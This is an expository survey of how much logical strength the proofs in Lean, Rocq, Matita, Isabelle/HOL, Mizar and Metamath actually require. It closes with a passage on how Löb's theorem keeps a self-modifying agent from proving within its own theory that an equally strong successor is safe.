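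| ATR₀ | The sets one gets by repeating the ACA₀ step along any countable well-ordering | Every closed game on ℕ is determined |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | A set for each property with a single "for all sets of numbers" in front | Every closed set of real numbers is a countable set together with a closed set that has no isolated points |

In every row after the first, the theorem is equivalent to the system's axiom, so the system is exactly as strong as the theorem requires. RCA₀ and WKL₀ have the same consistency strength as PRA, and ACA₀ has the same consistency strength as Peano arithmetic. Jeremy Avigad notes in Hanson's discussion that ATR₀ is as strong as Martin-Löf's type theory with universes. Universes of that weak sort would therefore be strong enough for four of the five rows.

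The classification has exceptions, such as Ramsey's theorem for pairs. By this theorem, if one colors every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one color. The theorem follows from ACA₀ but is not equivalent to any of the five systems. Also, the classified theorems are about countable or separable objects, so their strength is only a rough guide to the strength of mathlib's more general versions.

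The strength needed to prove that infinite games are determined can rise quickly with the complexity of their winning sets. Determinacy for closed games needs exactly ATR₀. Borel sets are ranked by how many times complements and countable unions must alternate to build them, and at the fourth level Z₂ cannot prove that every game is determined. Determinacy for all Borel games requires uncountably many iterations of the power set operation, but no inaccessible cardinal.

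## Universe levels in Rocq and Matita libraries

Researchers have translated parts of two libraries smaller than mathlib, one written for Rocq and the other for Matita, into theories far weaker than ZFC. No program can yet translate mathlib's proofs into ZFC itself. Matita is a proof assistant from the University of Bologna with nearly the same logic as Rocq. Like Lean, both have an impredicative Prop and an unlimited series of universes above it.

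### How Rocq assigns levels

Lean gives every universe in a definition an explicit level, if only as a formula such as u + 1. Rocq users usually just write Type. Rocq then creates a variable for the level and collects constraints on the variables as it checks the file. These six definitions produce three variables and three constraints:

```
Definition U1 := Type.                    (* level a *)
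Definition U2 := Type.                    (* level b *)
Definition U3 := Type.                    (* level c *)
Definition p : U2 := U1.                  (* a < b *)
Definition q : U3 := U2.                  (* b < c *)
Definition r : U1 -> U3 := fun X => X.    (* a ≤ c *)
```

The definition of p makes the first universe a member of the second, so a must be below b. Likewise, q puts b below c. The function r takes a type from the first universe and returns it as a member of the third. Because a type in Rocq also belongs to every universe above its own, r requires only that a is no higher than c.

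The constraints form a graph, with an arrow from each lower variable to the higher one. Rocq accepts the file unless some cycle of arrows includes a strict constraint. A seventh definition that made U3 a member of U1 would require c < a. Since a < b < c < a has no solution, Rocq would reject the definition and report a universe inconsistency. A cycle of only ≤ constraints is allowed, because it just makes the levels equal.

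If there is no bad cycle, one can number each variable by the largest number of strict constraints on any path leading up to it. Here a is 0, b is 1 and c is 2. The longest strict chain, a < b < c, contains three variables, so the file needs three levels, and r makes no difference. (Carneiro's way of counting would add a fourth, because the definition of U3 has a type of its own, one level above c.)

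Rocq's Print Sorted Universes command does this numbering for whatever files are loaded, but nobody appears to have published a counterpart to Carneiro's mathlib figure for any large Rocq development, including the standard library and Mathematical Components (the library behind the checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups).

Such a figure could also be higher than any single theorem requires. Unless the user asks for universe polymorphism, all uses of a Rocq definition share one set of level variables. If one file requires a < b and an unrelated file requires b < c, the library has a chain of three levels, though perhaps no proof uses all three.

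The Rocq library UniMath gives no bound on the strength of its proofs. Vladimir Voevodsky founded it to develop mathematics in the style of homotopy type theory, and its developers compile it with an option called type-in-type, which switches off the check for cycles. One reason is that Voevodsky wanted rules for moving a proposition from a high universe to a low one, which Rocq does not provide. With the check off, Rocq would also accept Girard's paradox, which can be used to prove any statement. UniMath's developers rely on their own judgment to avoid such arguments. Getting a bound would require switching the check back on and repairing whatever failed.

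### Matita's arithmetic without universes

A proof that uses many universes may not need them, and one way to find out is to try rewriting it without them. Dowek (2017), in *Analyzing Individual Proofs as the Basis of Interoperability between Proof Systems*, proposed doing this for existing libraries. He classifies proofs by the logics that can express them, rather than classifying theorems by the axioms they need, as reverse mathematics does, because one theorem may have both a very elementary proof and a very complex one. Translating a proof into a weaker logic gives an upper bound on the strength the theorem needs, which may be much lower than the bound from counting universes.

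The method relies on Dedukti, a proof checker with no fixed logic. One file states the rules of a logic, and other files contain proofs that refer to those rules, so a user can replace the rules and check which proofs still pass.

As a simplified example, Dowek compares simple type theory, the logic of HOL, with the calculus of constructions, the core of Rocq's and Matita's logic. The calculus of constructions allows three things that simple type theory does not:

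- The type of a function's output can depend on the input.
- The conclusion of an implication can mention the proof of its premise.
- A function can take a proof and return an object such as a number.

A proof that does none of these is already a proof in simple type theory, apart from notation. Real Matita proofs also use universes and inductive types, so the translation has to remove those.

*Reverse engineering on arithmetic proofs* (Thiré, 2016) began this work with Matita's arithmetic library. The goal was Fermat's little theorem, which states that if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The library used seven universes. Mathlib uses five or six, counting Prop, even though it includes cardinals and a model of set theory. Two universes are enough for arithmetic in HOL, one for propositions and one for everything else.

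Simply lowering every level by one eventually causes a type error somewhere, so Thiré wrote a tool called Universo, which works in four steps:

1. Replace every universe except Prop with a fresh variable.
2. Run Dedukti's type checker. Wherever it would reject the proof because two universes differ, record the constraint that would make them fit.
3. Solve the constraints.
4. Put the solution back into the proofs.

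Universo works much as Rocq does when a user writes Type, except that Universo starts from finished proofs and looks for a solution with as few levels as possible. The first version was about 500 lines of code and assumed that two universes would be enough, which made one of its rules for generating constraints incorrect in general.

Universo made most of the repairs, and Thiré made the rest by hand. The constraints were inconsistent until he changed a lemma in one proof. A third universe then remained in three places. He removed it from two of them by simplifying a definition. The last was in the proof of a theorem about sums over a range, and he made that theorem an axiom for the time being. Removing types that depend on proofs eliminated about 20 more theorems, none of which the proof of Fermat's little theorem used. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every theorem in the library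 can be proved without these features.

*Sharing a Library between Proof Assistants* (Thiré, 2018) presents the completed translation of Fermat's little theorem and the roughly 300 lemmas behind it into a constructive version of simple type theory with type variables. Thiré then exported the theorem and lemmas to Coq, back to Matita, and to OpenTheory, a common format for the HOL family of proof assistants.

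| System | Size | Time to translate | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedukti (simple type theory) | 1.5 MB | – | 0.1 s |
| OpenTheory | 41 MB | 18 s | 13 s |
| Coq | 0.6 MB | 3 s | 6 s |
| Matita | 0.6 MB | 3 s | 2 s |

The OpenTheory version takes the longest to check, probably because its proofs must spell out every computation step that the other systems perform automatically. The Coq version needs only three universes: Prop, one for ordinary types, and one for types that begin "for every type X", such as the type of an equality relation that works for all types.

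The exported library leaves the user about 40 constants to define and about 80 axioms about them to prove. For exponentiation, the axioms are n⁰ = 1 and nᵐ⁺¹ = nᵐ × n. The axioms let each system use its own definition of the natural numbers. They add no hidden logical strength and are easy to prove, and Thiré supplied the definitions and proofs for Coq.

Dowek notes that logicians expected Fermat's little theorem to have a proof in constructive simple type theory, but that neither existing formal proof was in that theory. The Matita proof used universes, and HOL Light's logic includes excluded middle and choice. *Dedukti* (2023) reports that many Matita proofs do not need the full logic with universes, and that many HOL Light proofs happen to be constructive.

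### The same arithmetic without impredicativity

Simple type theory has no universes, but it is still impredicative, since a proposition may quantify over all propositions. Felicissimo and Blanqui (2024) removed impredicativity instead in *Sharing Proofs with Predicative Theories through Universe-Polymorphic Elaboration*. They translated Matita's entire arithmetic library into Agda, a proof assistant in the tradition of Martin-Löf's predicative type theory.

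A small example shows the main difficulty in translating Matita proofs into a predicative theory. Let id be the proof that every proposition implies itself. In Matita, "for every proposition A, A implies A" is itself a proposition, so id can be applied to that statement and then to id, which gives another proof of the same statement. In a predicative theory, the statement "for every A in universe i, A implies A" belongs to universe i + 1. The outer id must therefore be at level i + 1, while the id it is applied to is at level i.

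A later version of Universo used an automatic constraint solver to handle any number of levels. However, it gave each definition a single fixed level, so this example required i = i + 1, which in Rocq's terms is a cycle in the constraint graph. When Felicissimo and Blanqui tried the tool on real libraries, it failed very early because later proofs needed the same basic facts at several levels.

The tool Predicativize makes definitions universe-polymorphic. It goes through the library in order, erases all the universes, and solves for the levels as formulas. The translated id has a level variable, so later proofs can use it at both level i and level i + 1. Some equations between levels have solutions but no most general one. For these, the tool uses heuristics and may produce a valid proof that is less general than it could be.

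The most general solution can be wrong. For the natural numbers, the method produces a separate copy of ℕ in every universe and a successor function that can take a number from one copy and return a number in another, so a user has to add the constraint that the two levels are equal. Felicissimo and Blanqui added such constraints for many definitions and rebuilt the inductive types and recursive functions in Agda by hand. The proofs, which make up most of the library, needed no changes.

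The translation took about 32 minutes on an ordinary computer. The compressed library takes up 67 KB in Matita, 640 KB in Dedukti and 190 KB in Agda. The Dedukti version is larger than the Matita one mainly because Dedukti stores complete proofs, while Matita stores short tactic commands. The translation gave Agda its first proofs of Fermat's little theorem and of Bertrand's postulate, which states that for every positive n there is a prime p with n < p ≤ 2n. Matita's proof of Bertrand's postulate had been hard enough to fill its own journal article. Agda accepts the translated library in its "safe" mode, which forbids unproved assumptions.

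This lowers the upper bound for the whole library considerably. The translated proofs use universes and ordinary inductive types without an impredicative Prop, so they fit in Martin-Löf's type theory, which is weaker than second-order arithmetic. The simple type theory version of Fermat's little theorem removes the universes but keeps impredicativity, so the theorem can be proved without either feature separately. It can also be proved without both at once, since the textbook proof by induction on a works in PRA, at the bottom of the ladder. Neither translation gets close to PRA, because both keep the structure of the original proofs and remove only features those proofs did not need.

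### Euclid in first-order logic

GeoCoq, a Rocq library on the foundations of geometry, includes a formalization of the first book of Euclid's *Elements*. In a talk on moving GeoCoq to other proof assistants, Coghetto and Narboux (2022) describe this part as "morally first-order". The formalization uses no inductive types, recursive functions or steps that rely on computation, although Rocq offers all of these.

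Yoan Géran used Dedukti to export Book I to several other proof assistants. According to EuroProofNet's *Translation from Dedukti to Minlog*, an application for a research visit to translate the proofs to another system, the proofs were by then in an encoding of predicate logic. Predicate logic allows quantifying over points but not over sets of points or over types, so there are no universes to count.

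Geometry of this kind is weaker than anything on the ladder, so its proofs use almost none of the foundation's strength. Euclid's axioms hold in the elementary geometry of the real plane, and Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides whether any statement of that geometry is true. The methods of Gödel's first theorem show that no such procedure exists for a consistent theory that contains even a modest amount of arithmetic. So the axioms of Book I cannot express and prove basic facts about whole numbers, let alone a consistency statement like Con(PA).

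The result covers only part of GeoCoq. *Formalization of Foundations of Geometry* (Narboux, 2017) reports that the library had 3,500 lemmas and 130,000 lines in March 2017. Other parts of the library construct addition and multiplication from geometry and compare many versions of the parallel postulate, and no one appears to have published a similar analysis of them.

### From small libraries to large ones

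These experiments are much smaller than mathlib. The formalization of Euclid's Book I has 235 theorems. Dowek counts about 340 lemmas in the arithmetic that was translated into simple type theory, and mathlib has some 650 times as many theorems. Elementary arithmetic and plane geometry are also the subjects one would most expect to need little strength. They have no general theorems about all rings or all topological spaces, which is where mathlib uses universes for more than bookkeeping. The experiments show that a library can use seven universes and need none of them, but they are weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole.

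Predicativize would need more automation to handle a much larger library. Felicissimo and Blanqui single out inductive types and recursive functions, which still take considerable manual work. Translating Mathlib to Agda poses a further problem because Mathlib uses classical logic throughout, whereas Matita's arithmetic library is constructive.

Dedukti also has to recognize when two formulas for a level always give the same number. Géran (2026), in *A Canonical Form for Universe Levels in Impredicative Type Theory*, studies this problem for logics like Rocq's and Lean's. The difficulty comes from Prop, which is level 0 here and exempt from the usual rule for function types. Level formulas therefore contain an operation called imax:

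```
imax(i, 0)     = 0
imax(i, j + 1) = max(i, j + 1)
```

The level formulas max(imax(x, y), x) and max(x, y) are always equal. If y is 0, both are x, and otherwise imax(x, y) is max(x, y). An earlier encoding in Dedukti did not treat them as equal, so it could reject a correct proof with a type error. Géran gives an algorithm that rewrites every level formula into a standard form, and has checked in Rocq that this form exists and is unique. Two formulas are equivalent exactly when their standard forms are the same. Dedukti has encodings of the logics of Matita and HOL Light, but so far only of parts of Rocq's.

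## What Isabelle, HOL Light, Mizar and Metamath show about needed strength

A proof in Isabelle/HOL or HOL Light gives a bound below ZFC without the work of translating it into a weaker theory, because the whole logic is already weaker than ZFC. A Lean proof doesn't automatically give such a bound, and in the discussion that Hanson began, Jason Rute doubts that Lean will ever be suited to measuring strength below ZFC. Mizar and Metamath have axioms that go well beyond ZFC, so their libraries can show how often authors use the extra strength when it is freely available.

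### Why HOL fits below rank ω + ω

HOL starts with a type of individuals and a type of truth values. For any types σ and τ it also has the type σ ⇒ τ of functions from one to the other. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, interpret each type as a set:

```
individuals     the natural numbers, ω
truth values    {0, 1}
σ ⇒ τ           all functions from the set for σ to the set for τ
```

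V_α contains the sets one can build in fewer than α rounds of taking power sets. A set's rank is the first α for which it is a subset of V_α, so ω has rank ω.

A function is a set of pairs, and set theory codes the pair (a, b) as {{a}, {a, b}}. If a and b belong to a set U, then {a} and {a, b} belong to its power set P(U), the pair belongs to P(P(U)), and a function made of such pairs belongs to P(P(P(U))). Each arrow in a type therefore raises the rank by at most 3. Functions from individuals to truth values form a set of rank at most ω + 3, and functions defined on those form a set of rank at most ω + 6. A type contains only finitely many arrows, so its set has rank below ω + ω and belongs to V_{ω+ω}. Benzmüller and Kirchner checked this bound in Isabelle for every type.

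ZFC proves that V_{ω+ω} exists, and hence that HOL is consistent. A single HOL proof needs much less, since it mentions finitely many types and so uses only finitely many power sets above ω. *A Formalization of Unique Solutions of Equations in Process Algebra* (2017) explains that the sets HOL requires fall short of ZFC mainly because they need not satisfy any form of Replacement.

The working systems have features that this small core lacks, but these do not raise the bound:

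- To define a new type, a user picks out a nonempty subset of an existing one, so the new type is no larger.
- A theorem about groups usually has a type variable for the group's elements. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) lets such variables range over a countable collection of sets. One can equally well start the construction from any larger set, so the theorem holds for groups of every size.
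- Isabelle lets users define a symbol such as + differently for different types. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) covers this practice using only a universe of sets that satisfies Zermelo's axioms.

Nearly all of HOL's strength depends on its axiom of infinity, which says that some function from individuals to individuals never takes the same value twice but misses a value. No finite set has such a function. Without the axiom, HOL has a model with one individual, in which every type is finite, and HOL cannot interpret arithmetic. With the axioms of infinity and choice, HOL is as strong as Mac Lane set theory.

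HOL has types for ℕ, its power set, the power set of that, and so on, but it cannot prove that any one type is large enough to contain copies of them all. This is why HOL cannot prove Borel determinacy.

HOL proofs can also be translated into set theory automatically, which is not yet possible for Lean proofs. *Formalizing Foundations of Mathematics* translates the foundation of Isabelle/HOL into ZFC. It also describes Krauss and Schropp's 2010 translation from Isabelle/HOL into Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory, where each translated theorem is proved again.

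### What people have proved in HOL

The Archive of Formal Proofs is a refereed collection of Isabelle developments, organized like a journal. Its *Statistics* page for the released version lists 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas in 5.4 million lines. The development version has 1,042 entries and about 330,300 lemmas. The archive is roughly the size of mathlib, although authors divide proofs into lemmas differently.

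Much of the Archive of Formal Proofs verifies algorithms, programs and security protocols, and its most widely used entry is about positions in lists. That material probably doesn't need much logical strength, so the Archive's mathematics is a better test. It includes Roth's theorem on arithmetic progressions, the theory of elliptic functions, and the Seifert–van Kampen theorem from topology. It also includes the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The pieces are only sets of points in space, a few power sets above ℕ, even though the theorem is notorious for how much it takes from set theory.

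The checked proof of the Kepler conjecture is among the largest formalizations in any system. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and colleagues published the formal proof in 2017. They did most of it in HOL Light and one part, a classification of graphs, in Isabelle/HOL. The proof is long because it combines geometry with a great deal of computation, including thousands of inequalities between real functions, but none of this involves large sets. Stating the conjecture takes only the language of second-order arithmetic, because the centers of the balls determine a packing and form a countable set of points, which one can code as a set of natural numbers. HOL is an upper bound on the strength needed to prove it.

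*Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) formalizes schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, in plain Isabelle/HOL. It met a challenge from some people who doubted that HOL could handle schemes at all. Schemes looked like a harder case for HOL because a scheme is a space with a ring attached to each open set, and the ring changes with the open set. In Lean, a function can send each open set to a ring on its own type, but in HOL all the values of a function have the same type. The formalization relies on locales, which are named bundles of parameters and assumptions. One type holds everything that might belong to any of the rings, and the ring for each open set is a subset of that type with its own addition and multiplication.

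The result fits McLarty's proof that Grothendieck's theorems need only the finite levels of sets. It achieves much less than that proof, since defining schemes comes long before étale cohomology in the subject. But it shows that the supposed obstacle was notational.

HOL often limits what one can state rather than how much logical strength one has. A HOL theorem can hold for every type, but "for every type" can appear only at the front of the statement. Benzmüller and Kirchner could not fully state a compactness theorem for this reason. In the full theorem, if some premises imply a conclusion, then finitely many of them do, and the same finite selection works whichever type one builds the models in. Stating the last part would require putting "for every type" after "there is a finite selection". They settled for a separate theorem for each type, although the full statement follows easily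 from the proof and needs no larger sets.

### The entries that add set theory

Paulson (2022), in *Integrating Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with higher-order logic*, writes that many researchers have found HOL not expressive enough and tried to combine it with set theory. In the 1990s Mike Gordon, who popularized HOL, added a type of all sets to it. Steven Obua extended Isabelle in a similar way to create HOL-ZF, which he used to formalize John Conway's theory of two-player games. In that theory a game consists of two sets of games, the positions each player can move to. HOL has no type of all such games, because by Cantor's theorem a type cannot contain a separate member for each of its own subsets.

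Paulson's version, *ZFC in HOL*, is logically equivalent to Obua's but works more smoothly with the rest of Isabelle. It adds a type V of sets, a function that gives the members of each set, and the axioms of ZFC.

The combination of HOL and ZF is slightly stronger than ZF alone. In *Wetzel* (2022), Paulson gives an argument for this that Gordon credited to Kenneth Kunen. HOL has types above V, the type of all sets, so it can define truth for sentences about V. It can then prove that the ZF axioms are true and therefore that ZF is consistent. ZF with one inaccessible cardinal provides a model of the combination, so the combination's strength is between ZF and ZF with one inaccessible, far below Lean's.

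Seven entries build directly on *ZFC in HOL*, which is 0.7 percent of the released Archive. (At least one more, a completeness theorem for a version of HOL called Q₀, builds on one of the seven. The count also leaves out any users of HOL-ZF.) Two of them develop category theory, where the category of all sets is a natural object of study. The other five are about combinatorics, analysis and logic, and they seem to need less than they assume:

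- *Ordinal Partitions* includes a theorem of Jean Larson. Color the pairs of members of the ordinal ω^ω red or blue. Then either some subset with the same order type as ω^ω has only red pairs, or for each number k some k members have only blue pairs. The ordinal ω^ω is countable, so HOL has plenty of room for it.
- Wetzel's problem is about families of analytic functions that together take only countably many values at each point. Paul Erdős proved that all such families are countable exactly when the continuum hypothesis is false. Nothing here is larger than a set of functions on the complex numbers.
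- Two entries prove Q₀ sound, and one of them also proves it consistent, using a model with one individual. Benzmüller and Kirchner prove both results for a closely related logic in plain Isabelle/HOL.
- Benzmüller and Kirchner use V themselves to prove HOL with infinity and choice consistent. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in plain HOL. But their argument uses V only through seven assumptions, and Replacement is not among them.

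The first two use set theory for its ready-made theory of ordinals and cardinals, and plain HOL would probably be enough for someone willing to do without that theory. Importing an axiom is therefore weak evidence that a proof needs it, just as using Type 3 in Lean is weak evidence that a proof needs that universe.

### Twenty-two instances of Replacement

A few entries in the Archive use Isabelle/ZF instead of HOL. The most ambitious applies forcing to the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers has the size of either ℕ or the whole real line. Forcing starts with a countable model M of ZFC that is transitive, meaning that every member of a set in M is also in M. Adding a suitable new set G produces a larger model, M[G], and the choice of G determines whether the continuum hypothesis is true in M[G].

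Replacement is a separate axiom for each formula that defines a function, so ZFC has infinitely many instances of it. Gunther, Pagano and colleagues (2022), in *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing*, found that M needs to satisfy only 22 of them, together with the axioms of Zermelo set theory and choice:

| What the instances are for | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Transitive closures, ranks and the V_α hierarchy | 4 |
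| Order types and the series of infinite cardinals | 4 |
| Making the eight instances above true in M[G] | 8 |
| Names for the new sets, and the relation that determines what is true in M[G] | 3 |
| A combinatorial lemma used to show that different cardinals remain different | 2 |
| A weak form of choice, needed only to make the continuum hypothesis true | 1 |

The first 21 are enough to make the hypothesis false. Constructing a larger model at all takes just seven, the four in the first row and the three for names and truth.

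Gunther and colleagues arrived at the list partly by accident. They had not managed to write a program that would prove each instance of Replacement automatically, so they handled the instances one at a time and could see which ones they were using. They then shortened the list. Replacing the library's proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem with an older one by Zermelo removed at least one instance, and reorganizing other parts removed 12 more. Some of the remaining instances are needed only because of how Paulson had arranged the underlying library. Mathias has described a far weaker theory in which forcing works, so 22 is an upper bound.

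The count concerns the axioms that M must satisfy. The Isabelle proof itself works in ZF, and it assumes that M satisfies every instance of Separation. Requiring only finitely many instances of Replacement still lowers the strength needed. Forcing usually starts from a model of ZFC, which ZFC cannot prove exists. But for any finite number of Replacement instances, ZFC proves that some V_α satisfies them along with Zermelo's axioms, and one can shrink this V_α to a countable transitive model suitable for the proof. Han and van Doorn's Lean proof, by contrast, implies Con(ZFC).

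### Mizar's universes

Mizar is the oldest proof assistant still in use, and its library has roughly 75,000 theorems. Its foundation is Tarski–Grothendieck set theory, whose distinctive assumption is Alfred Tarski's Axiom A. According to this axiom, every set N is a member of some set M with three properties:

- Every subset of a member of M is a member of M.
- For each member X of M, some member of M contains all the subsets of X.
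- Every subset of M is either a member of M or the same size as M.

In *Grothendieck Universes*, Pąk (2021) works out in Mizar how such sets M correspond to Grothendieck's universes. For every set, Axiom A provides a larger inaccessible cardinal, so there is no limit to how many there are. Mizar's foundation is stronger than Lean's because it proves the single statement that there are infinitely many inaccessibles, which is enough to prove Lean consistent.

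The axiom also implies a much more basic fact, that every set has a power set. Given a set x, take an M that contains it. Every subset of x is a member of M, so separating out the members of M that are subsets of x gives the power set of x. Lang (2009) checked this derivation in Metamath as *grothpw*.

Carneiro (2013) also verified in the same system, in *grothac*, that choice follows. The ordinals in M form an ordinal. That ordinal cannot be a member of M, since it would then be a member of itself, so by the third property it is the same size as M. Matching the members of M with the members of this ordinal well-orders M. Each member y of x corresponds to the set {y}, which belongs to M, so x can be well-ordered too. Carneiro notes that choice comes from the particular way Tarski phrased the axiom, and that the existence of inaccessibles alone would not give it.

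Mizar derives power sets and choice from Axiom A instead of giving them separate axioms. A program that traced axioms through the library would therefore find that any theorem involving the power set of ℕ depends on an axiom that provides unboundedly many inaccessibles. As with Lean's lemma about the empty sum, that dependence would reflect how the designers arranged the foundation.

Mizar authors seem to work with universes explicitly only rarely, even though every author has an unlimited supply of them. *Non-Trivial Universes and Sequences of Universes* (Coghetto 2022) traces several versions of the concept back to the beginning of the library and cites 22 articles in which they are useful, while the library has well over a thousand articles. The 22 are not a complete count, and an article can inherit a dependence on universes without mentioning it.

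### Metamath's axiom lists

Metamath's main library, set.mm, includes the same axiom but keeps it separate from the axioms of ZFC. According to Metamath Proof Explorer's *Axiom ax-groth*, the axiom is meant to provide a framework for category theory. In set.mm, groups and rings are sets, and it is natural to treat categories as sets too, but the category of all groups is too large to be one. *Grounding the axiomatic reals*, a discussion among contributors, raises universes as a solution, since the groups inside a given universe form a set.

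Power sets and choice have their own axioms, so contributors have no reason to derive them from the stronger Tarski–Grothendieck axiom. The library marks both Lang's and Carneiro's derivations "New usage is discouraged", which helps keep that axiom out of unrelated theorems.

Metamath comes closer than Lean or Mizar to recording directly what its proofs use, because each theorem's web page lists the axioms behind it. The best published figure is Gonzalez's 1.22 percent for choice, or about 580 theorems. No one appears to have published the corresponding totals for Replacement or the Tarski–Grothendieck axiom, although a program called metamath-knife can list every theorem that depends on a given axiom.

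*Size of Metamath/set.mm* (Wheeler, 2025) reports 124 axioms in the library, far more than set theory requires. Wheeler's example is "1 is a complex number", which contributors proved from set theory and then restated as an axiom so that later proofs would not depend on one particular construction of the numbers. A theorem about real numbers may therefore list the restated axioms and omit the set-theoretic ones behind them. To count dependence on Replacement correctly, a program would have to trace each restated axiom back to its proof.

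### Whether authors choose mathematics that fits

People choose what to formalize and which system to use, so the Archive might contain little that needs more than HOL because anyone who needed more used another system. Manthe proved Borel determinacy in Lean, and could not have done so in plain Isabelle/HOL. People have also used Lean to formalize much recent algebraic geometry, including perfectoid spaces and, in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a new theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze.

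But mathematics formalized in a stronger system doesn't necessarily need that strength. Dependent types make objects such as schemes easier to work with, whatever axioms the theorems require. In Hanson's discussion, Timothy Chow names Scholze as one of the few people who care about staying strictly within ZFC. Schemes might still seem to be beyond HOL if no one had tried to formalize them in it.

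*ZFC in HOL* gives a partial check on the selection effect. It lets Isabelle users who find HOL too weak import stronger axioms without leaving the system, and only a handful of entries have used it. Mizar provides another check, because its users never had to avoid strong axioms and still wrote few articles about universes. Neither check covers people who never considered these systems, or subjects that nobody has formalized.

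Authors also choose their proofs, and someone working in HOL may replace an argument that uses large sets with one that doesn't. A proof in a weaker theory lowers the upper bound on what the theorem needs, so this choice doesn't bias the estimate. It does affect how much we can learn from the evidence about working in that theory. Hundreds of authors have written proofs in HOL without finding them unmanageably long, so McLarty's worry about proofs in weak theories seems to have little force at this level. But most of the Archive's mathematics was known before anyone formalized it, and the mathematicians who discovered it could use whatever concepts they liked. It is much harder to judge whether they would have found the same proofs if they had been confined to HOL.

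## How Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving an equal successor

The proof libraries suggest that an agent could do most of its mathematics in a theory far weaker than the foundation it starts with. But an agent that builds successors can use the extra strength, because Löb's theorem prevents it from proving, within its own theory, that this theory's conclusions about safety are true.

### Löb's theorem

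Gödel's first theorem uses a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a theory can prove the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it always can, by an argument that applies to much more than Henkin's sentence.

Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can recognize. Write □A for Pr_T(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical sentence that T proves A. Löb's theorem is then:

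```
If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.
```

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out, relies on three facts about provability, called the derivability conditions:

- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and T proves the result of any finite calculation.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
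- D3: T proves □A → □□A. This is D1 carried out inside T.

It also relies on the fixed-point lemma, which Gödel used to construct his sentence. For every formula C(x), there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). B is in effect the statement that B itself has property C.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B, by the fixed-point lemma.
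2. □(B → (□B → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □B → □(□B → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □B → □□B, by D3.
6. □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → A, from line 6 and the assumption that □A → A.
8. B, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □B, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything before that holds for any sentence A, true or false.

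If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A amounts to Con(T), and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But Löb's theorem also applies to true sentences. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so it cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, then every one does", even though all its theorems are true. Many logics of knowledge, by contrast, have an axiom that whatever one knows is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

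### Where the approval fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-verifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent has a goal and a theory T in which it can prove statements about the world and about computer programs. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "if action b happens, then either nothing changes or the goal is met". The agent performs b only if it has proved Safe(b) in T.

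One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but perhaps searches for proofs more cleverly. Before the agent can build it, it must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has three lines:

1. For every action b, if the successor performs b, then T proves Safe(b).
2. For every action b, if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).
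3. So for every action b, if the successor performs b, then Safe(b).

The agent can prove line 1 from the successor's source code, which lets the successor act only after a checker has accepted a proof. The argument fails at line 2, which is uniform reflection for T applied to the formula Safe.

Suppose that T proved line 2. A proof that every action is safe yields a proof for each action, and T can verify this. From this and line 2, T proves that if T proves that every action is safe, then every action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is safe. An agent using T could justify any action, including destroying what it was meant to protect. A theory that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones therefore cannot prove line 2.

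Someone who believes T's theorems can see that line 2 is true and that the successor is safe, but the agent cannot use this reasoning in T.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) reach the same step with an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a fallback action for each situation, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. So if T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than its fallback. The same argument would justify approving a successor with the same design, but it assumes that T's theorems are true. If T could prove what the argument needs, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that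 no possible action is worse than the successor's fallback.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares describe a further problem. If the machine does not rewrite itself, it carries on as a Gödel machine with the same theory, which it cannot prove consistent. If that theory is inconsistent, the machine's future self could accept any policy, and might by luck accept the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

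### Why reading the successor's proofs is not enough

The agent could try to avoid line 2 by checking the successor's proofs one at a time. When the successor finds a proof of Safe(b), the agent reads it and then has its own proof of Safe(b), so it doesn't need reflection. This is a workable way to use a clever assistant, but the successor could never act until the agent had followed its reasoning, so the agent would still be making every decision.

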